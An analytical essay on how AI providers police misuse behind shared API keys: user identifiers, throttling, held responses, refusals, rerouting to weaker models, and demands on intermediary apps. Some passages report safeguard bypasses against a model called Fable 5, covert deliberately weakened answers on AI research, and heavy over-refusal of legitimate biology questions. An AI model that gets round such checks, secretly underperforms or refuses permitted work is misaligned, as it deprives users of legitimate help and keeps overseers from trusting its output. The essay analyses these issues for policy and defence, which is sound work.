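A plain hash of an email address protects it less than it seems to, because anyone can hash a list of known addresses and see which results match, even though the function can't be run backwards. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could test five billion addresses in a few seconds. Account numbers are even easier to guess. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic tries to recover identifiers this way, but anyone who obtained a leaked set of plain hashes could try it.

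Mixing in a secret known only to the app solves this problem, as long as the secret doesn't leak too. The app could instead assign each user a random code and keep a list that connects codes to accounts. Random codes also let the app remove its own link between a person and their code by deleting that user's line from the list.

Neither method stops the provider from connecting one person's requests to each other, since that is the purpose of the identifier. Without one, the writing app's million monthly requests arrive as a heap. With one, the provider can pull out the 50 that belong to a single user, which might include a cover letter with a name and address, a message to a divorce lawyer and a draft about an illness. The text may already identify the person, and the code then attaches the name to the other 49 requests. (Engineers who proposed identifiers for people sharing one IP address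 ran into privacy concerns as well.)

A gateway can give more than one company the same identifier for the same person. If OpenAI's service fails and Vercel sends the request to Anthropic instead, the identifier goes with it. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate value for each provider, which Vercel uses in place of the common one. This takes little work and doesn't weaken either provider's ability to block the user.

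Changing every user's code each month would limit how much of a user's activity the provider could link over time. It would also unblock every blocked user each month, unless the app kept its own list of blocked accounts and refused to serve them. An app that handles especially sensitive conversations, such as a counselling service, might reasonably accept the extra work of keeping that list.

For most products, the loss of privacy seems justified if the app uses a secret or random codes to create the identifiers. The provider already receives the text of every request, so the identifier adds only the link between requests from the same user. It also makes the app's other users much less likely to lose access because of a stranger's misuse. The case for identifiers is weaker for a small tool that only colleagues use, because its operator can probably find an abuser from its own records, and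 a broader block would affect fewer people.

### The effect on the intermediary

Blocking one user puts strong pressure on that user but almost none on the app. The writing app loses a customer who made up a tiny share of its traffic, and it may not have to refund the subscription. If its operator is careless, the provider has in effect moderated the app for free, and the operator has no new reason to check who signs up. Pressure on a careless operator has to come from the risk of losing access for the whole organisation, which OpenAI reserves the right to cut off after repeated violations.

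The promise of narrower blocks works better on operators who are already honest, because it gives them a reason to send identifiers. Suppose the writing app earns $2,000,000 a year. Revoking the whole organisation's access for one week would put about $38,000 of revenue at risk and annoy 19,999 innocent users. Adding a hashed account number to each request might take a developer a day. If the operator saw only a 5% chance of such a revocation each year, the expected loss would be about $1,900 a year. That probably exceeds the cost of the developer's day in the first year, and the total certainly does by the second or third.

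This incentive depends on the provider keeping its promise. If OpenAI suspended whole organisations that sent identifiers as readily as those that didn't, developers would gain nothing for the work and the loss of privacy. Under its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI "may" limit its action to the affected user, so it could still suspend the whole organisation. Developers would have much better reason to believe the promise if OpenAI published how often it blocks one user and how often it cuts off a whole organisation, with and without identifiers.

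## Slowing, holding or restricting traffic

Blocking an identifier is a drastic response when a provider only suspects misuse. The provider has several milder options, some of which affect many more people than others.

| Measure | What it can fall on | What someone using the writing app would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate limit | One user or the whole key | Failed requests, mostly at busy times |
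| Held response | One request, or every request from a user or account | A longer wait |
| Refusal of a flagged request | One request | No answer to that request |
| Loss of one model or capability | One user or the whole organisation | Errors, unless the app switches to another model |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | One request, one conversation or a whole account | A somewhat worse answer |

### Lower rate limits

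A *rate limit* caps how much a customer can send in a given time, often a minute. Providers set rate limits for all customers, largely to share out computing capacity. *Throttling* a user or a key means lowering its limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to list throttling among its published penalties for misuse, perhaps because it works badly on a shared key.

If the provider halved the writing app's traffic to 500,000 requests a month, the average user would get 25 requests instead of 50, but the abuser's 200 harmful requests would take up only 0.04% of the new limit. If the provider instead rejected half of all requests at random, the abuser would get about 100 through and could resend the rest.

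A limit per minute would probably affect the abuser even less. A million requests a month is about 23 a minute on average, but writers mostly work during the day, so the app might send 80 a minute in the afternoon and three a minute at night. A limit of 40 a minute would turn away half the afternoon's requests but none at night, so an abuser who worked at 3 a.m. might never notice it.

If the app sends user identifiers, the provider can instead limit one suspected user to, say, ten requests a day. The average user sends fewer than two a day, so an innocent user limited by mistake often wouldn't notice. Someone editing a thesis the night before a deadline would notice, but they would lose much less than if the provider had blocked them.

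### Misuse that needs volume

Limiting requests can deter misuse that is only worthwhile in bulk. With a limit of ten requests a day per account, a seller of fake reviews who wants 100,000 a month would need about 333 accounts. At $10 each, the accounts would add more than $3,000 to the seller's costs, which might be enough to end the business. Copying a model also takes many answers, as the millions of exchanges in the distillation campaigns suggest. But the same limit wouldn't stop someone who needs only one good answer about a poison.

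That person may still need to send many requests if the model's safeguards refuse most attempts. In one of Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could rewind or restart whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every general method of bypassing its safeguards, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

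Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. A program that tried every ten seconds would have a 97% chance of success within an hour. If the provider limited the account to ten attempts a day and took three days to investigate and block it, the abuser would get only 30 attempts and about a 26% chance of success. So throttling can help against misuse that needs only one answer, if something else makes that answer hard to get. It doesn't help for long if accounts are free, because an abuser who used up ten accounts this way would have a 95% chance of success.

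### Holding a response for a check

Models usually *stream* their answers, sending a few words at a time, so a user could see part of a harmful answer before a check finishes. For a user who may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay streaming, which it describes as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". It holds the whole answer until its checks finish and sends it only if it passes. OpenAI suggests that developers add a loading spinner so that the short delay doesn't look like a fault.

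Stopping the abuser depends on the check, because the delay alone is only an annoyance. A ten-second delay on every request would add about eight minutes of waiting a month for someone making 50 requests. Someone editing cover letters could easily tolerate that, but the delay would ruin a feature that suggests the next phrase as the user types.

These checks can apply to a single request or to a whole account. OpenAI may check a single request to its GPT-5.6 models because of the request's content. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check everything the account sends to two of those models, including requests unrelated to biology or hacking. This period has no fixed end date, because new activity that looks risky can extend it.

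A single user can usually end the delay by changing what they ask for, but it isn't clear how the rule treats an app with many users. If OpenAI counted the whole writing app as one account, the abuser could keep 20,000 people waiting for as long as the abuse continued, and the app's 1,000 false flags a month might have the same effect even without an abuser. OpenAI's general guide describes the delay as applying to a user, so sending user identifiers presumably reduces this risk.

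### Refusing one request

Refusing only the flagged request doesn't affect the rest of the key's traffic. OpenAI adds this measure to its cybersecurity checks for organisations with *zero data retention*, meaning it doesn't keep the content of their requests. A request that looks suspicious may return a `cyber_policy` error, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI doesn't give its reason, but a provider that keeps no text can't review requests later, so it has to act while handling them.

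Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5 and models of similar capability, and requires customers to let it keep all traffic to these models for 30 days. Anthropic says this helps it detect attacks spread over many requests and identify false alarms. Some customers will dislike this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private test on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

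Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped and usually names a category, such as cyber or biology. An app that checks only for errors could easily miss the refusal and show the user a blank page.

A refused request still counts against the customer's rate limit, so an abuser who sends the same forbidden request thousands of times could use up capacity that the writing app's other users need. The app should therefore set its own limit for each user.

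Anthropic also charges for some refusals, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies even when the model has produced no output, but only in three categories where Anthropic measures few false alarms: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The charges are small. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens (fragments of words), which would cost about 0.4 cents at Fable 5's launch price, so 10,000 such attempts would cost about $41. On a shared key, the bill goes to the intermediary, here the writing app. The charge might prompt the app to look for the abuser, but it won't deter the abuser directly.

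### Losing one model or capability

A provider can also withdraw its most dangerous model and leave the others available. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds with GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. This would affect all 20,000 of the writing app's users, though the damage would be modest if its developers could switch to an older model that edits cover letters nearly as well.

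The same measure is much harsher for a customer who needs the capability. The writing app would lose nothing if OpenAI took away its access to a specialised hacking model, but a company that tests banks' security might have to stop work.

An incident in June 2026 affected far more people, although it wasn't a response to a particular abuser. The US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A provider that can't tell an app's users apart has the same problem on a smaller scale.

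### Rerouting to a weaker model

Rerouting sends a request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers sent requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps reroute automatically and tell the user. API customers have to turn rerouting on, and otherwise receive a refusal. After rerouting a conversation, the API sends its later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour, without affecting other conversations on the key.

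Rerouting protects against harms that only the stronger model can help with. It doesn't protect against scam emails, which the weaker model could also write if it agreed to. Anthropic faced a similar problem after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same ones. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. If the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the new classifier disrupted honest programmers' work for very little added safety.

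Fable 5 also provides the best figures on how much rerouting affects ordinary work. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those sessions presumably involved real misuse, so the rate of false alarms was presumably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how many legitimate users were affected, because someone who works in biology might trigger the safeguards every day and a novelist might never do so.

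Independent testers found this unevenness in Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results, which help show the effect on innocent users because the testers were not trying to do harm. Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, and evaluators running a harder test of long tasks reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about 93% to 56%. A provider that looked only at the overall score would conclude that the refusals had affected almost nobody.

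Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now get through much more often, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. The toxicologist in the earlier example would probably still get the weaker model.

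Results from later classifiers suggest that many of the early interventions were avoidable. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's, and that the trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Measures of resistance to attack changed little. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in some dangerous areas and so needs less protection against misuse.

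### Buying time, and when it becomes a penalty

Most of these measures make sense as temporary steps while the provider investigates. If the provider sees 200 flags on one identifier on a Friday evening, it could start checking each of that user's answers before releasing it, and continue until a reviewer reads the requests on Monday. If the user is a nurse asking about overdoses, the provider can lift the restriction, and the nurse has lost a few minutes. If the user is the abuser, the checks have probably stopped some of the harmful answers, and the provider has good grounds for a block.

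This justification gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts. A user who has had a month of delays, with no reason, end date or contact, has been punished without anyone deciding to punish them. OpenAI's temporary revocations under its cybersecurity rules avoid much of this because they come with an error code and a way to request access back early. Its account-level checks do less well, because giving feedback on a response doesn't immediately remove them and the person using the writing app may not know that OpenAI is involved.

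Rerouting can be particularly confusing, because a worse answer is harder to recognise than an error. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, though the API's logs recorded which model had answered. A developer who didn't read the logs might have spent days looking for a fault in their own program. Affected accounts could regain the stronger model by joining a programme that verifies users' identities. OpenAI recognised that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

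Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which gave deliberately less effective help with building advanced AI systems without telling the user, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, it apologised within days and made the restriction visible.

Keeping a restriction secret has some advantages. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. An abuser who doesn't know about a restriction also has less reason to open a new account. But an innocent user who doesn't know about it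 can't report the mistake, so the provider loses one of its main ways of finding out how many mistakes it makes. On a shared key, the operator would also be selling a worse product without knowing why. During an investigation, a short delay with a vague explanation seems defensible, but deliberately giving bad answers does not.

OpenAI already gives customers better notice of a different problem. When its monitoring system detects that an AI agent may have misread its instructions, it can stop that one conversation and alert the customer. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the alert includes the request's ID, so the customer can find the affected work in its own records, and a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a rule. A similar alert for throttling or rerouting would let the writing app check on the user and object if the provider was wrong. If OpenAI kept the current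 design, the alert would be less useful to customers with zero data retention, because it leaves the reason blank for their requests, according to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*.

### Leverage over the intermediary

The operator of the writing app may not believe a threat to suspend its key over one abuser, because the provider would lose the app's fees, cut off 19,999 innocent people and look foolish if it were wrong. A threat to hold every response for a day, or to withdraw the newest model for a week, is easier to believe. The provider loses little by carrying it out, can reverse it quickly and can repeat it next month if the operator does nothing.

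Mild measures can also get the operator's attention. A two-person company that doesn't read its email for a week would miss the whole warning period OpenAI usually gives, but it would probably notice within an hour if users started complaining about slow answers.

How much pressure this creates depends on what the app needs. If its users can't tell the newest model from last year's, losing the newest one gives the operator little reason to act. An app that reaches several providers through a gateway could send its traffic to another provider. A careless operator might prefer a few slow afternoons a year to paying for a moderator. Repeating the same mild penalty would then achieve nothing, and the provider would have to be willing to impose a harsher one.

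## Requiring the intermediary to act

Slowing or restricting traffic leaves the operator to decide what to do about the abuser. The provider can instead tell the operator what to do and set a deadline, threatening to suspend the key if the operator doesn't comply. The writing app's operator has the records to find the abuser and can close that account without affecting anyone else.

### What a provider can demand

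Most directly, the provider can require the operator to find the person behind certain requests and close their account. The provider supplies the times of the requests and any identifier they carried, and an operator with good logs could find the account in an afternoon. The operator can reply without naming the person, which keeps their email address out of the provider's files. For example, it can say that it closed the account behind identifier 7c1e09 on Tuesday and explain what will stop the same person from signing up again.

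An operator that keeps poor records can't do this, so the provider has to ask for changes that will make it possible next time. It could require the app to send identifiers, make users log in, or ask for a payment card. These changes take longer because developers have to write code, and they inconvenience everyone who uses the app.

The provider can also require the operator to moderate. Anthropic offers customers a free filter that checks prompts in real time. It suggests that people at the customer's company review what a filter flags, and that the customer limit users to a fixed set of prompts. The writing app could replace its free text box with buttons for shortening a paragraph and correcting its grammar. This would make it much harder to get advice about poisons, but it would also annoy users who liked asking their own questions.

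If the intermediary is a gateway or an approved reseller, the provider might require it to verify its business customers and find out what they are building. A demand about one end user has to pass through every layer, and each delay leaves less time to act. If the provider gives a gateway seven days and the gateway takes three to forward the notice, the writing app has four days left to respond.

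An intermediary can't honestly meet some demands without harming innocent users. The writing app would produce about 1,000 false flags a month even with no abusers, so an order to get below 800 flags would force it to turn away novelists and nurses. An order to close one account and keep it closed is much better, because the app can carry it out and the provider can check whether the misuse stops.

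### What the contracts allow

Under clause 8.1 of the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend or terminate an end user's account if that person breaks the agreement or causes a security emergency. If the customer doesn't act promptly, OpenAI may do so itself. This works well for an employee's account in a company's ChatGPT workspace, which OpenAI runs, but OpenAI can't close account 48213 in the writing app's systems. On its own, it can only block the identifier the app sends, and if the app sends none, it can't act against one particular user.

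Clause D.2 of Anthropic's commercial terms requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify the customer's own identity and its use of the service. Anthropic could ask the writing app's operator who runs the app and what it does, and probably how it handled a flagged account. The clause doesn't mention the identities of the customer's users, so it is less clear that Anthropic could require the operator to name a user.

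The terms of the Google Maps Platform, which supplies maps to other companies' apps, give customers 24 hours to correct violations of the acceptable use policy. ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination* reproduces the clause, under which Google notifies the customer and asks for a correction when it learns that the customer or any of its end users is violating the policy. If the customer doesn't correct the violation in time, Google may suspend all or part of the customer's use of the service until it does. These apps also put many users behind one customer, so the comparison is useful, but it isn't evidence of how Google treats customers of its AI models. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy covers AI agents, but the 24-hour deadline in the Maps terms doesn't necessarily apply to them.

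OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements each give a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before the provider can end the contract over it. Neither requires the provider to wait that long before a suspension. OpenAI's usual seven-day warning before it withdraws GPT-5 comes from its developer guide, so an operator probably can't treat it as a contractual right.

In its *Business Terms*, apparently an earlier version of the Services Agreement, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve a problem before suspending access. In the May 2025 agreement, it promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, unless there is good reason not to, and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem. An operator would probably prefer the older promise, since its users would notice even a short outage.

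### How long to wait

The writing app's abuser sends 200 harmful requests a month, or about seven a day, and may continue until the operator acts.

| Time allowed | Where it applies | Harmful requests in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Violations on the Google Maps Platform | 7 |
| Usually 7 days | OpenAI's warning about high-risk use of GPT-5 | 47 |
| 14 days | A warning that a developer described on OpenAI's forum | 93 |
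| 30 days | Serious breaches, before OpenAI or Anthropic ends the contract | 200 |

Forty-seven answers about a weapon could do a great deal of damage, far more than 47 fake reviews. On the first day, the provider can block the abuser's identifier or hold the answers to their requests for checking, without cutting off the whole app. It can still give the operator a week to explain how the person got in and how the operator will keep them out.

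All of these deadlines are too long for a stolen key. The thief in the Mandiant case made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, so a provider that gave the victim a day to respond would have acted too late.

### The theory behind the pressure

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, coined the term *gatekeeper liability* for holding private parties liable for another's misconduct when they can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a client's false accounts. The writing app can similarly refuse to forward the abuser's requests, which ends the abuser's access through the app because the abuser doesn't hold the key.

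Having that power doesn't prove that the pressure is worthwhile. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct penalties deters wrongdoing more efficiently than the alternatives, which is hard to establish. The case is easier to make for a shared key without identifiers, because the provider has no contract with the abuser and can't block them individually. If the app sends reliable identifiers, the provider can block the abuser directly, so a demand on the operator has to achieve something more, such as keeping the blocked person from returning.

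A threat to suspend a shared key is also a threat of *collective sanctions*, penalties on a whole group for what one member did. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, who explains that an authority might punish people it doesn't consider responsible because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the person who is. The threat gives them a reason to do so. Spam blocklists put pressure on network operators in a similar way.

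Levinson's reasoning applies to the writing app's operator but hardly to its users. The 19,999 innocent writers have never met the abuser, can't see what the abuser sends and can't close anyone's account. They can only complain or cancel, so their losses help the provider only by hurting the operator. Developers who share an employer's gateway are more able to help, since one of them might notice what a colleague is doing. According to Dillbary and Miceli's *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), the few articles on collective liability praise this sort of mutual monitoring, and most ignore its costs.

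Experimental evidence is limited and not very encouraging. Chapkovski had 108 people at Columbia University play a game in groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project, which paid every member half a token for each token invested. A computer checked the group's contributions about a third of the time. Under individual sanctions, a member who put in fewer than 11 tokens lost seven. Under collective sanctions, all three members lost seven tokens if any of them put in fewer than 11. Some groups could also pay to punish their own members.

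Collective sanctions did no better than individual ones. Members contributed about eight tokens on average under both rules when they couldn't punish each other. When they could, they contributed an average of 11.35 tokens under individual sanctions and 10.03 under collective ones, although the theory predicts that collective sanctions help most in that situation. The difference may not be reliable, because a regression that accounted for repeated choices by the same person showed no clear overall effect.

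The computer in this game could always identify who had fallen short, whereas a provider usually puts pressure on an intermediary because it doesn't know which users are at fault. The penalty was also too small to make a selfish player obey, since a one-in-three chance of losing seven tokens is an average loss of about 2.3, while investing 11 tokens leaves the investor 5.5 worse off. So the experiment doesn't rule out that a stronger threat would work on an operator that has information the provider lacks. But people tended to contribute less in the round after a collective penalty, and an honest operator that lost its key despite banning every abuser it could find might be similarly discouraged.

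### When policing pays

An operator can likewise compare the cost of obeying with the expected penalty. Suppose the writing app would have to spend $5,000 a month to police its users properly, and a suspension would cost it $120,000, or about three weeks' revenue. If the operator sees a 10% risk of suspension each month, its expected loss is $12,000 a month, so policing saves money as long as it removes most of that risk. At a 3% risk, the expected loss is $3,600, and doing nothing is cheaper. The break-even risk is about 4.2% a month, or one suspension every two years.

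This assumes that policing removes all the risk, which it won't. If it cuts the monthly risk from 10% to 4%, it saves $7,200 and is still worth its $5,000 cost. If it cuts the risk only to 7%, it saves $3,600 and isn't. The incentive therefore depends on how much less often the provider suspends careful operators than careless ones. If it suspended both equally often, operators might fear suspension but would have no financial reason to hire a moderator.

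An operator that earns money from abusers has a further reason not to act. If banning them would lose the writing app $4,000 a month in subscriptions, the total cost of policing is $9,000 a month, and the break-even risk rises to 7.5%. But a monthly risk of 3% adds up to about a 31% chance of at least one suspension in a year. A start-up that couldn't survive a suspension might sensibly pay for policing even though it costs more than the average loss.

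The provider can also encourage policing by making it cheaper. If a free filter cut the writing app's costs from $5,000 to $3,000 a month, policing would pay even at a 3% risk. This seems a better first step than raising the risk, because a higher risk means more suspensions, including some of honest apps, whereas a free filter mostly just uses some of the provider's computing power.

These figures exclude the harm to the abuser's victims. The operator loses nothing from that harm unless someone sues or the provider acts, which is the main argument for putting pressure on the operator.

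### Cox v. Sony

The US Supreme Court recently considered what an internet provider owes when it keeps serving customers it has good reason to think are breaking the law. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company sent the internet provider Cox over 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' addresses to alleged copyright violations. Cox issued warnings and suspended some service, but music companies considered this inadequate and sued. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

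The Court unanimously reversed the judgment on 25 March 2026. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged people to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. A company is not liable merely because it continues to serve customers knowing that some of them will infringe.

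Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. A 1998 law protects online services from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, including having a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability and so have little reason to keep meeting those conditions. The writing app's calculation follows the same reasoning, but here the risk is almost zero. Her argument is a prediction, and the ruling contains no evidence that providers have stopped policing their customers. They might continue for other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity.

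The decision doesn't limit what an AI provider can demand under its own contracts, so OpenAI can still require the writing app to remove an abuser and suspend the app if it refuses. The ruling concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a chatbot's user commits fraud or builds a weapon. The Congressional Research Service expects it to make copyright suits against AI companies over their users' infringement harder to win. Lawsuits would then put less pressure on intermediaries to act on copyright infringement, and the provider's own demands would matter more.

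An appeals court had separately rejected a claim that Cox was liable for profiting from infringement, because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. An AI provider that charges per request might have a harder time making the same argument, since it earns more when an abuser sends more requests.

### Banning innocent users

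An operator threatened with suspension has good reason to ban too many people. The writing app earns an average of $100 a year from each user, and a suspension would cost it $120,000. The operator would break even by banning a suspicious user if keeping them added a one-in-1,200 chance of suspension that year, so it could rationally ban someone who was almost certainly innocent.

The operator could go further and ban every flagged user. If its own classifier made as many mistakes as the provider's, it would flag about 975 innocent users in a month. Losing them all would cost the operator $97,500 in annual revenue, less than one suspension would cost. The provider would see a quick, forceful response and might well count it as a success.

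Those users would have trouble getting anyone to take responsibility. The operator could blame the provider's demand, and the provider could say it never told the operator to ban them specifically. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* discusses regulators that require firms to inspect and punish the companies they deal with, and warns that a badly designed system gives the enforcing firm unaccountable authority. An AI provider is even less accountable to the public than a regulator is.

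The provider can reduce this risk by including its evidence with each demand and asking for action against particular accounts. It can also tell the operator that it will accept a reasoned explanation of why a flagged user did nothing wrong. If the toxicologist's operator explains what the requests were for and the provider still treats the reply as a failure to comply, the operator will learn to ban similar users without first asking about their requests.

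### AI Dungeon in 2021

A rushed demand can go badly, as a dispute between OpenAI and the start-up Latitude shows. Latitude made AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which OpenAI's model continued the story a player typed. The game had more than 20,000 players a day, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). At the time, OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude.

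In early 2021, it emerged that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. Wired reports that OpenAI discovered this with a new monitoring system and asked Latitude to take immediate action. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, claims that the company learned of the stories because players were publishing them, and that it raised the issue with OpenAI itself. Latitude agreed with the ban on this material, but objected that OpenAI made it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which didn't allow sex or the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed it was at real risk of losing access.

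OpenAI's filter would have disrupted a large part of AI Dungeon. A player who exploited a security flaw to download stories from the game examined 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting explicit sexual content. Wired's interviews suggest that much of this involved only adults.

Latitude rushed out its own filter. Players complained that it triggered a warning when they mentioned an "8-year-old laptop", and the company later admitted that it had automatically banned some people by mistake. Some banned players hadn't written the offending text. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude says it later found that OpenAI's underlying model contained some too, so the game could produce forbidden content on its own. Latitude therefore couldn't always meet a demand to find the responsible user, because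 sometimes no user was responsible.

Latitude says OpenAI also required it to have people read players' stories, a practice it ended in August 2021 after players objected to the invasion of privacy. OpenAI's own investigation led to a leak. In May 2021, about 100 extracts from AI Dungeon stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon reports that OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor who was labelling data to help detect sexual content involving children, and that the data included stories shared without Latitude's knowledge.

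The demand made Latitude act quickly, but it also angered many innocent players. Latitude later changed its main provider and stopped depending on a single one, so any future threat from one provider would be much weaker. Neither Wired nor Latitude gives figures for how much the forbidden content fell, so it is hard to judge what the mistaken bans achieved. Latitude also has an interest in blaming the deadline, though Wired reported the false alarms and the players' revolt at the time.

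The material was serious enough to justify acting at once. OpenAI might have done less damage by spending a few weeks checking the model's answers itself, only for this material, while Latitude built and tested a better filter.

### Operators that can't comply

Latitude at least had staff who could work on a filter. Many apps have one or two developers, and even a reasonable demand may be more than they can manage in a week. In the OpenAI forum thread *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer with thousands of users had received a warning that mentioned 14 days, and thought that finding the problem, fixing it and releasing the update might take longer. OpenAI's moderation tool sometimes added more than a second to each request. It also produced false alarms, and the developer said blocking everything it flagged would kill the apps.

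The developer didn't know how to pass. OpenAI might have been looking at the share of requests that broke its rules, or checking whether the app used the moderation tool. Other participants couldn't tell whether the 14 days were for making changes or for OpenAI to judge the account. More than a week later, the developer had heard nothing more and feared a sudden termination on day 14. This is one person's experience, and OpenAI may have improved its warnings since. But if a demand doesn't explain what would satisfy it, the operator spends much of the time before the deadline guessing.

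A provider could reasonably extend the deadline for a small operator that has taken a temporary precaution, such as closing new registrations or limiting each user to a few requests a day. An extension without any precaution would mostly help operators that want to delay.

### Relays

A relay service can't comply without giving up its business, because proper verification would drive away many of its buyers. If the provider orders it to ban a customer, it can say it has done so and then give the customer a new code.

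A warning may even help the relay, because seven days' notice would give it plenty of time to move its buyers to replacement accounts. If there is strong evidence that a key belongs to a relay, the provider should skip the demand and close the linked accounts together.

When the evidence is weaker, the provider can make a demand that an honest gateway could easily meet, such as providing the company's registration, a sample customer contract and a short call with someone responsible for abuse, all within two working days. An honest gateway probably has the documents already and would need only an hour or two. A relay could forge them, but it would have to forge a new set for each of its accounts, and each forged company would give the provider another chance to notice that the same people were behind them.

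## Suspending or revoking the whole key

If an operator ignores a demand from the provider, or the misuse is too dangerous to leave running until the deadline, the provider can cut off everyone behind the key. How many people this affects depends on whether the provider cancels one key, suspends a project or suspends the customer's whole organisation.

### Keys, projects and organisations

According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, the owners of an OpenAI organisation can see all its projects and keys, set a spending limit for each project, and archive projects. Nobody can use or update an archived project, according to OpenAI's API specification as reproduced by AprovanLabs.

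Suppose the writing app has one project for its 15,000 free users, one for its 5,000 paying users and one for its support staff's tool. If OpenAI cancelled the free project's key, every request using that key would fail until the app's developers replaced it, which might take a few minutes. If OpenAI suspended the free project, a new key in that project wouldn't work either, but the paying users and support staff would be unaffected. Suspending the organisation would stop all three projects.

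Cancelling a key does very little to stop misuse when the operator is careless, because the operator can create a new key and let the same users back in, including the abuser. It works much better against a thief, who has only the stolen key.

Suspending only the project where the abuse happens seems a reasonable compromise, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to list it among its penalties. The operator could get around the suspension within an hour by moving the free users to another project's key. But the provider would see the harmful requests move too, and would then have good evidence that the operator was acting in bad faith.

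Customers can ask OpenAI for a second organisation, but its *Can I create an additional Platform API organization* recommends using projects instead. Projects are simpler to manage, but a single suspension could then affect all of a company's products.

### Replacing a stolen key

The provider should cancel a stolen key at once, even though this interrupts the victim's users. The thief in the Mandiant case was spending about $2,000 a minute, while the writing app earns about $230 an hour. If its developers slept through an eight-hour outage, the app would lose at most about $1,840 in revenue, less than the thief could spend in a minute.

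The victim may have to pay for the stolen calls. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer is responsible for the fees its account incurs, and neither that agreement nor OpenAI's makes an explicit exception for theft. A provider might waive the charges, but the victim can't rely on that. Both agreements require customers to report unauthorised access promptly, so a victim that notices the theft first shouldn't wait to hear from the provider.

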